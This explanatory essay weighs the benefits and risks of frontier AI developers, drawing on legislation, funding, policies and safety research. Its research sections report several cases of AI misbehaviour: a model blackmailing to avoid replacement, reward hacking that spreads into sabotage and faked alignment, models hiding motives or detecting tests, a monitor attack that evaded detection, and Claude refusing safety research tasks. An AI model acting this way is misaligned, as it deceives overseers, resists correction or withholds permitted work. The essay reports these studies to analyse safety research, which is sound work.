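# The benefits of being a frontier AI developer, and how they weigh against the risks

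## What is a frontier developer, and what does it claim to gain?

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. These companies sell access to their models, and some also warn that the technology could end in catastrophe. They argue that they should build it anyway because being at the frontier lets them do good that less advanced developers could not. They say they can study the most advanced systems directly, set an example for rivals, and tell governments what is coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made this argument most formally, in periodic reports that assess whether the benefits of its work justify the risks.

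The word "frontier" is imprecise, but California set a legal definition of "frontier developer" in Senate Bill 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. As the National Law Review explains, the act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, and has the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Because the threshold measures the size of a training run rather than how a model compares with its rivals, more companies will tend to cross it as computing gets cheaper, unless the state revises it.

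"Frontier" is ordinarily a relative term, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plainly qualify in late 2026. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety pact, are a rough guide to the wider group. In September 2026 they were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The list shouldn't be read as a ranking, because Nvidia is on it mainly as a chipmaker and it includes no Chinese companies. A company can also be a frontier developer without selling its best model. Anthropic still counts as one, although it has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

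### Private gains and public benefits

Frontier developers can raise a great deal of money. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that precedes a public sale of shares in the United States. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about the AI industry, put the money raised at $141 billion, the money on hand at $131 billion, and commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Basu reported that a leaked version of the prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

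Money and computing power are private gains: they go to the company, its staff and its investors. So does talent. None of them gives an outsider a reason to want the company to exist. The argument at issue concerns a different list, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, sets out under three heads:

- **Beneficial uses.** Anthropic puts extra effort into applications with high social value. Its examples include discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofits, and software links to scientific literature that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the preceding 28 days.
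- **Practical safety measures.** It develops ways of reducing risk and makes them cheap enough for a company under competitive pressure, in the hope that other developers will adopt them and lawmakers will see that they are workable.
- **Information.** It tests its own models for dangerous abilities, publishes what it finds and advises policymakers. Anthropic believes that working with leading models gives it credibility it would otherwise neither have nor deserve.

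Anthropic counts here only the benefits it adds beyond what the industry as a whole provides. This excludes much of what customers get from Claude, because they could get it from a rival's model.

A company that wants to provide the public benefits also needs private gains to fund them. Frontier training is enormously expensive, and in practice the money comes from customers and investors. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks odd, and explains it by a belief in widely shared prosperity (Altman, 2026). But a company that had quietly dropped its public aims would earn the same revenue, so commercial success shows that a developer can afford to do good but is very weak evidence that it is doing so.

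### Where the argument comes from

OpenAI made this argument before Anthropic existed, in its Charter, a statement of principles that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the leading edge of capabilities to address AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

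But the same document pledges that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. On this reading, leadership is a means to an end, and the company should give it up once somebody else can do the job.

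OpenAI later added reasons closer to the ones Anthropic gives. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models, and *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* says that its pursuit of leadership could inspire other organisations. The newest statement, Altman's principles of April 2026, is more modest. It does not claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, and it includes the sentence "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone."

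Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) set out the company's founding case for working at the frontier, which was mostly about research. Anthropic wrote that a major reason it existed was its belief that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It argued that its most serious worries might only arise in systems near human level, and that researchers without access to such systems would struggle to make progress on them. It acknowledged that safety research on large models might speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, but thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. As an example of balancing these concerns, it said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for research rather than releasing it, and begun deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

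In *Anthropic*, his public notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak objected that it didn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate. He also objected that it didn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Both objections were fair to the 2023 text.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how competition for staff and customers pushes rivals to match a company's responsible practices. Anthropic's aim has grown since 2023. Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI, across all companies, lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. In the same passage, he acknowledges a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence on its rivals but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

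### The argument in four premises

Neither company has written the argument out as a proof. Assembled from these texts, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it.
2. Some good is possible only from the frontier.
3. This company will do more of that good than whoever would take its place.
4. That good exceeds the harm that the company's own work adds.

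The conclusion is that the company should stay at the frontier. It needs all four premises, and quite different evidence bears on each.

Part of the case for being a frontier developer is that AI is coming anyway. As technical evidence, Anthropic's *Core views* pointed to scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as developers add computing power and data, and to growth of about tenfold a year in the computation behind the largest models. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". But these trends describe what happens while companies keep investing, so they don't show what would happen if one company left. To judge that, we need to know how close the others are and whether governments could stop them all. With several developers near the front, the departure of one would probably not prevent powerful AI, but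 it might well delay it. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, yet he also proposes laws to slow development down, which would be pointless if the pace were fixed. The claim is therefore much stronger about whether powerful AI will arrive than about when, and the timing matters a good deal in assessing the harms.

The natural way to test whether a benefit is possible only from the frontier is to compare frontier developers with people who work elsewhere. If academics, small nonprofits or government institutes get similar results with older models or limited access, the case for being at the frontier is weaker. OpenAI's remark about its best safety work doesn't settle this, because a company with the best models will naturally do most of its work on them. The need to be at the frontier may also differ by benefit. A discount for nonprofits requires a good product but hardly a world-leading one,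 whereas testing a new model for dangerous abilities before anyone else has seen it requires early access. Anthropic itself says there are many other ways to have a positive impact, and that it does not want to preserve its position at all costs.

The third premise is about character, and the evidence is past behaviour, especially behaviour that cost the company money. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The pause in general releases is also evidence of this kind, though how much Anthropic gives up depends on how long the pause lasts. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then released models that did, from Claude 3 Opus on,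 without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If the accusation is true, it is a reason to trust the company's present assurances less, even if releasing the models was sensible.

A good record is still not enough to show that a developer is better than the companies that would replace it. If Anthropic closed, its customers and researchers would spread across the remaining developers, and nobody can observe how those developers would then behave. Every developer can also claim to be better than its replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right, but only if the companies that would replace them are on average worse than either. If each would mainly be replaced by the other, at least one of them is wrong.

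The last and hardest step is to weigh the benefits against the harms. The harms include whatever the company's own models might do or help others do, and the company's part in speeding up AI development. Anthropic says rivals may train their systems on Claude's outputs (a practice known as distillation), learn from leaked methods, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that the business works. It calls these effects difficult to quantify and says it is not obvious whether faster development raises or lowers risk overall. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In *Core views*, Anthropic reasoned that if safety turns out to be easy, what it does matters little; if the problem is hard but solvable, its research could matter a great deal; and if the problem is practically unsolvable, its job would be to prove that and warn others. The same research programme could therefore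 do great good or hardly any, depending on how hard safety is, which nobody yet knows.

Outsiders can check some of the inputs. For example, they can review how the company interprets tests of its models and safeguards, which provide evidence about the direct risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A review like this can correct the estimate of direct risk, but it can't establish whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

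### The documents in which Anthropic does the weighing

In Anthropic's published reasoning on the fourth premise, *catastrophic risk* means the risk of the most severe harms from AI, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. California sets a far lower threshold, which the National Law Review gives as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

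The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk, first released in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy for version 3, in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. That version took effect on July 8 and was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page on December 2.

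A *system card* accompanies the release of a model and reports tests of its abilities, behaviour and risks. Anthropic also publishes a broader *risk report* every three to six months, which assesses the company's activities as a whole, including its safeguards, and covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The report must also contain a *risk-benefit determination*, in which Anthropic explains whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified. The first report appeared in February 2026, followed by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval.

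The *Long-Term Benefit Trust* (LTBT) is a body separate from Anthropic's shareholders that helps choose the company's board. It receives every risk report. Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, it can also request an *external review*, in which an outside organisation sees more than the public version, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The Trust ordinarily has no vote on the report itself, but both the board and the Trust must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the risk that Anthropic's systems add to what rivals' systems already pose. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

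## Does safety research need a developer's own frontier models?

Anthropic's original case for building frontier models was that safety research needs them. Besides the worry that serious problems may appear only in near-human systems, Anthropic gave three other reasons in 2023. First, some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model revises and grades answers using written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. Second, researchers need to know how a method's performance changes as models grow, because the models they most want to make safe don't exist yet. Third, Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

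These are good reasons for safety researchers to have frontier models to work on, but not yet for their employer to build them, since researchers could also rent, borrow or download a model. The case for building them depends on what a developer has that its customers lack: the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), the training data, versions saved partway through training, unreleased models, records of real use, and enough computing power to train again with one thing changed. *The Checklist*, a plan written from inside Anthropic, treats the company's safety work as largely dependent on its access to frontier technology, so a botched training run would set back safety as well as sales.

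### What each kind of study needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on one's own data. White-box access lets the tester fully see and control the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and the signals that drive its training. The paper treats background information and time separately, because deep access is much less useful to someone who has it for only a few days.

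They wrote their scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities. Applied to safety research in general, it comes out roughly like this:

| Kind of study | What the researcher needs | Possible without building a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how a released model behaves | Black-box access | Yes, as a customer |
| Testing an unreleased model | Early access and enough time | Only if the developer agrees |
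| Reading or altering a model's internal activity | Activations, and usually weights | Yes on open-weight models; on closed models only if the developer agrees |
| Training a flaw into a model | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Yes, on open-weight models and some commercial ones |
| Finding how a flaw arose in a developer's own training | Training data and tasks, saved versions, computing power | Hardly, unless the developer publishes them |

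### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers study what a model's activations represent, and Anthropic does a lot of this work. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and averaged them to get a pattern, or vector, for each emotion. Then they tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations, a technique called steering. Adding the "blissful" vector as the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, the rating system from chess, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

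The most important result for safety concerns blackmail. In a simulated office, the model learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across such scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The "desperate" vector also increased cheating on coding tasks, in some cases with no sign of emotion in the text, so someone reading only the output could have missed the cause.

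Outsiders have already reproduced part of this. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. In both models, the main axis of difference between the vectors correlated with how pleasant people rate each emotion. The correlation peaked at 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 for Claude. A second axis correlated more weakly with how arousing each emotion is, at 0.45 or less, compared with 0.66 for Claude.

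The ETH Zurich group had to reconstruct the method from Anthropic's description because Anthropic had not released its code. The group did no steering, so it can't confirm that the vectors cause anything. Lack of access didn't prevent it from steering, since anyone can steer an open-weight model. But an outsider could not have studied the version of Claude that blackmailed, because Anthropic never released it and the released version rarely behaves that way.

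Outsiders are in a weaker position when they question what Anthropic's results mean. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the method cannot distinguish representations of an emotion from those of the situations in which people tend to have it. If the vectors track situations, steering acts only on a proxy, and a monitor built on them would miss some of what drives the behaviour. The objection seems strong, and Sofroniew and colleagues concede that details of the stories may contaminate their vectors. But the critique has to draw its proposed test from a system card that Anthropic published, because a critic without Claude's weights can't rerun the experiment with better controls.

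Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a stronger case for doing safety research inside a frontier developer. The method uses three copies of a model. The first stays unchanged and supplies activations. Researchers train the second to turn an activation into a passage of text, and the third to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original, which encourages the second copy to write text that captures whatever the activation encodes.

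Anthropic tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had deliberately given a hidden motive. Auditors with the tool identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time, and auditors without it less than 3% of the time. The tool helped, but auditors using it still usually failed, and its explanations sometimes include invented details.

Anthropic also ran the tool on its models' safety tests. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the tool's explanations contained signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, although its answers never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

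The method did not need a frontier model. Anthropic demonstrated it on an older, smaller model and has released the code, along with trained versions for several open models. But the findings about testing required access to the specific models studied. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the test is much weaker evidence of safety, and studying Llama would not reveal whether Claude does this. The comparison with ordinary conversations also required user records, which only the developer holds.

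### Training models to misbehave

One of the most influential safety findings of 2025 came from outside the frontier developers. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without disclosing this to the user. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the resulting models gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect, in which training a model in one narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly in general, emergent misalignment.

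According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen, and some models produced statements that humans should be enslaved. GPT-4o is a closed OpenAI model, but customers could fine-tune it through a commercial service, and Qwen's weights are public. The discovery therefore required capable models, but the discoverers did not have to build them. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has since listed emergent misalignment among the dangers it watches for in training.

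Researchers deliberately train some models to have a flaw so that they can study the problem before it arises on its own in a system that matters. Such a model is called a *model organism*, a term from biology for a species that laboratories study in place of another. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach to investigate whether a developer's ordinary training could accidentally produce emergent misalignment.

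*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examines reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by making its program quit before any tests can run. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that allowed this kind of cheating. Models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and fake good behaviour. Of the remedies they tried, the most reliable was *inoculation prompting*, in which a prompt during training describes the cheating as acceptable. This stopped the cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour, and Anthropic used it as a backup measure in training Mythos Preview.

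This study drew on things only a developer has, although the training also included synthetic documents and so wasn't an unmodified production run. Outsiders have since tried to get the same effect with open models, and their results conflict. Jose and Stastny of Redwood Research trained Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model ended up cheating almost every time, and its misalignment rose as it learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

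Jose and Stastny then tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then approved of reward hacking when asked about it, even under adversarial questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its average score on ten measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. This result is useful to any developer hoping to instil beliefs this way, and the experiment used a model nearly two years old.

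In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a different result with the open models Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS. The models learned to cheat but showed little misalignment on most tests, and inoculation prompting gave no measurable benefit. The choice of model may partly explain this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after fine-tuning on one set of exploits, GPT-OSS models used new exploits more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

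Together, the outside studies show that the effect is real but far from universal, which Anthropic could not have established by experimenting on Claude alone. But they cannot show whether Anthropic's own training tasks produce misaligned models. Testing that required access to those tasks, and another developer would have to repeat the experiment on its own tasks.

Even Anthropic's researchers sometimes prefer an open model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then tried to identify each version's hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by ordinary chat, and 58.0% when it could also use a second model to generate many passages for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the target's internals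 helped on the easier targets, but did worse than the best black-box tools, which don't need that access. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the internals.

Because the base models were open, the team could release everything, and others have used it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models against criteria set in advance, and only seven displayed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to pass. Outsiders can't check model organisms built on Claude the same way, since Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. The AuditBench team did benefit from insider access, because some of its training conversations came from a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests and is not available to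 ordinary customers.

Model organisms built on Claude are hardest to replace when they are used to test Anthropic's own safety process. By April 2026, Anthropic had run four exercises in which it audited models it had deliberately misaligned. The audits detected misaligned models in the earlier exercises but missed the latest one, which put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's monitoring tools did catch the behaviour. Experiments on an open-weight model could have suggested that such a flaw is possible, but could not have shown that Anthropic's audit would miss it.

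The same document warns that findings from Claude Sonnet 4 may not carry over to Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview is "much more capable". This supports the original argument, since even a fairly recent model may be a poor guide to the newest. But it also complicates the argument, because developers that have a frontier model don't always use it for their research. Much of the inside work described here used Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4 or Llama. The gap between inside and outside research is therefore smaller than the gap between the best closed and best open models would suggest.

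### Open models, borrowed access and outside testers

Open-weight models are the least restricted substitute, because anyone can download one, inspect it, retrain it and publish the results without asking permission. They trail the best closed models by some months, and researchers often use models that are older or much smaller than the best open ones, probably because large models are expensive to train. Most also come without their training data, so a researcher can study a flaw but can't trace where it came from. Apertus is an exception, with its data and code fully open. Open models also depend on someone paying to train them and choosing to release them.

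Outside researchers can work closer to the frontier when a developer gives them access to its models. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a programme that has given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it was on sale. Many others study Claude as customers. In February 2026 Anthropic estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers were looking for serious misalignment in its released models at any given time. It based this loosely on over 1,000 citations of its Constitutional AI paper in 2025 and over 900 posts mentioning Claude on LessWrong, a discussion site. Anthropic concedes that both numbers overstate the amount of relevant work.

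A customer can't see a model's activations, and can't study a model that isn't for sale. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small set of customers, and its pause in general releases will keep more models out of reach for as long as it lasts. This makes being an insider more valuable, but only because the developer chose to restrict access. Although that choice may well be right on safety grounds, it would be odd to count the resulting advantage as a benefit of having built the model.

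Government institutes and independent evaluators can see some models before release, and they find things that developers miss. The UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in AI safety research tasks. Anthropic had not noticed these refusals, which it described as rare in ordinary use and easy to get around.

The main limit is time. Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most models. Testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed. They can find obvious problems, but they could hardly have carried out the emotion study.

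METR has had deeper access. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Claude's behavior when Anthropic's employees use it, and found several new weaknesses. The best attack strategy escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic has fixed some of the new weaknesses and said that none was as severe as those it already knew about. METR has also seen unpublished evidence when reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments, beginning with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

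So people who have never built a frontier model can work closely with one. Charnock and colleagues think developers could give outsiders much more of this access. An outsider could query a model's activations through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, and contracts and audit trails could reduce the risk of leaks. This would take staff time and might delay releases. At present the developer decides who gets access, for how long and to what, and it can refuse people whose findings might embarrass it.

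If law or contract guaranteed that access, a safety-minded organisation would have much less need to build its own frontier models. Some need would remain, because retraining a frontier model to find the source of a flaw takes computing power that few outsiders could pay for, and nobody can study a frontier model unless someone has built it. But several companies are already building them, so the research argument supports Anthropic doing so only if the other builders would do less of this work themselves or let fewer outsiders do it.

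### Who publishes, and who gets hired

Much published AI safety research comes from outside frontier developers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 795 papers on AI safety and reliability from six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and 383 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It defined the field broadly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted only research on developing AI safely, and found 80 papers from leading companies between January 2022 and July 2024. Neither count includes companies' unpublished research, which could be substantial.

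The companies' papers are much more influential, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each receiving far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Access to frontier models may explain the gap by making research better, but better-paid researchers, larger computing budgets or fame could equally explain it, and the citation counts can't separate these explanations. Strauss and colleagues add that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies then refine.

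The figures also suggest that companies leave some of their advantages unused. They have records of how people use their models, yet only 4% of their generative AI papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The share was 6% for the universities, which have far less data. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm its own product causes. That explanation is plausible. However, the count relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some papers.

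Frontier developers may also reduce outside safety research by hiring people who would otherwise have done it independently. In that case, part of a developer's safety research replaces work that would have been done elsewhere. There is very little evidence on this. Strauss and colleagues remark that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back, but they did not count the moves. *AuditBench* has eleven authors, of whom five were Anthropic staff and five were in the company's fellowship programme. A fellowship might draw someone away from a university or bring in someone who would never have entered the field, and a list of authors can't show which.

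A researcher who moves to a developer may well get more done there, with better models and more computing power. The main loss would be work whose value depends on the researcher's independence, such as replicating the developer's results, disputing its interpretations or testing its models before release, which an employee is badly placed to do.

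## Do other developers copy a frontier developer's safety practices?

Safety research at one company protects only that company's users unless other developers adopt the results. Anthropic hopes they will, and its February risk report describes the plan as "developing, de-risking and then exporting" safer practices. Under this plan, a developer invents a practice, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and refines it on its own products until it costs little and rarely annoys customers. The developer then publishes the method, and rivals adopt it because it is now cheap, because their customers or staff have come to expect it, or because they think a regulator will soon require it.

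Anthropic argues that it needs to be a competitive company to reduce the drawbacks of safety practices. An academic can invent a filter, but a rival developer can object that it would slow the product down or refuse too many harmless questions, and a company with paying customers is in the best position to show otherwise. Anthropic writes that outside such a company, "we would simply be theorizing about how to make these practices work". This is a decent argument for having real customers but a weaker one for having one of the world's best models. A developer a year behind could measure a filter's effects on speed and refusals about as well, although the leaders might take less notice of the results.

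Anthropic says one original aim of its Responsible Scaling Policy was to start a *race to the top*, in which competition gives companies reasons to strengthen their safeguards. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which companies weaken their safeguards to compete.

We should expect imitation alone to spread only the less burdensome safety practices. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) considers what would happen if one laboratory let hostile outsiders try to replicate its safety claims. The laboratory would bear the burden of disclosure, documentation and delay, and would gain nothing unless its competitors did the same.

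### The spread of safety frameworks

The best-documented case is the frontier safety framework, a company's policy for assessing and responding to severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's, and say that many modelled theirs on it.

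Anthropic can't take all the credit for frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that METR introduced the concept in 2023, before any company tried it. METR does not build frontier models, so inventing the concept did not require a frontier developer, although trying it did. If Anthropic had declined, OpenAI or Google DeepMind might have gone first. OpenAI's framework came only three months after Anthropic's, which is quick for such a policy, so OpenAI may already have been working on it.

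Governments then pushed more companies to adopt safety frameworks. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to assess their models for severe risks and mitigate them, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies beforehand. The other nine frameworks came afterwards, so the promise at Seoul is a more direct explanation for them than Anthropic's example, although the three existing policies made it easier for governments to ask for more. Eight of the twenty signatories did not produce a comparable framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with none at all, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. California and the European Union have since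 written frameworks into their rules, so it's now hard to tell whether a company is copying other developers or following those rules.

The twelve documents also differ a good deal in what they contain. METR compared them in December 2025, before Anthropic's latest rewrite:

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
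| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The elements that every company adopted are the ones a software company would probably want anyway. Conditions for halting development could make a company fall behind its competitors, and a third of the frameworks lack them. Cohere's framework mostly concerns malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, so the case for counting it as a descendant of the RSP is weak.

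Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

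That figure counts against the idea of a race to the top. Every one of those commitments was public and some company had already judged it acceptable, yet no company came close to adopting them all. The gap was widest in governance, where a company using the best available practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Anthropic was the only company to describe a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and the only one with a clear oversight body outside its board. Other companies could copy both without a research breakthrough. Anthropic has also been slow to copy others. OpenAI scored 90% for its standing committee of safety advisers, while Anthropic scored 10%.

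On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on external audits. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with weaker models may find such commitments easier to make because it is less likely to have to keep them. Their scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

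Anthropic probably led other companies to adopt safety frameworks sooner, especially the few that did so before the Seoul summit. The document's more demanding contents spread much less than its form.

### Techniques

Safety techniques are harder to trace than policies because a company could copy a technique without announcing it. Anthropic says that several of its methods "are now widely used", including Constitutional AI, Petri (an open-source tool for auditing a model's behaviour) and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. It also says that Clio, its system for studying how people use Claude while preserving their privacy, has inspired similar work elsewhere. Anthropic does not name a rival developer that uses any of these methods.

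Researchers outside the companies use Anthropic's work, as their studies of inoculation prompting and AuditBench show. This helps the science, but it doesn't show that rival developers have changed how they train their products. Evidence of that would be a rival's system card that reports AuditBench results, or a description of its training that credits inoculation prompting.

Classifiers are a better example of copying. These are smaller models or detectors that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. Anthropic developed increasingly accurate ones to meet its own policy and activated its stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. It says that some other companies have since built classifiers for biological weapons "in a similar vein". This claim is about rivals' practices rather than citations, but Anthropic again does not name the companies.

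OpenAI's documents confirm that it uses the same general approach against hacking. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's layers of protection around the model Astra: training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen the system's traffic, and later detection of abusive accounts. When it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI had also added detectors that read the model's internal activity. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

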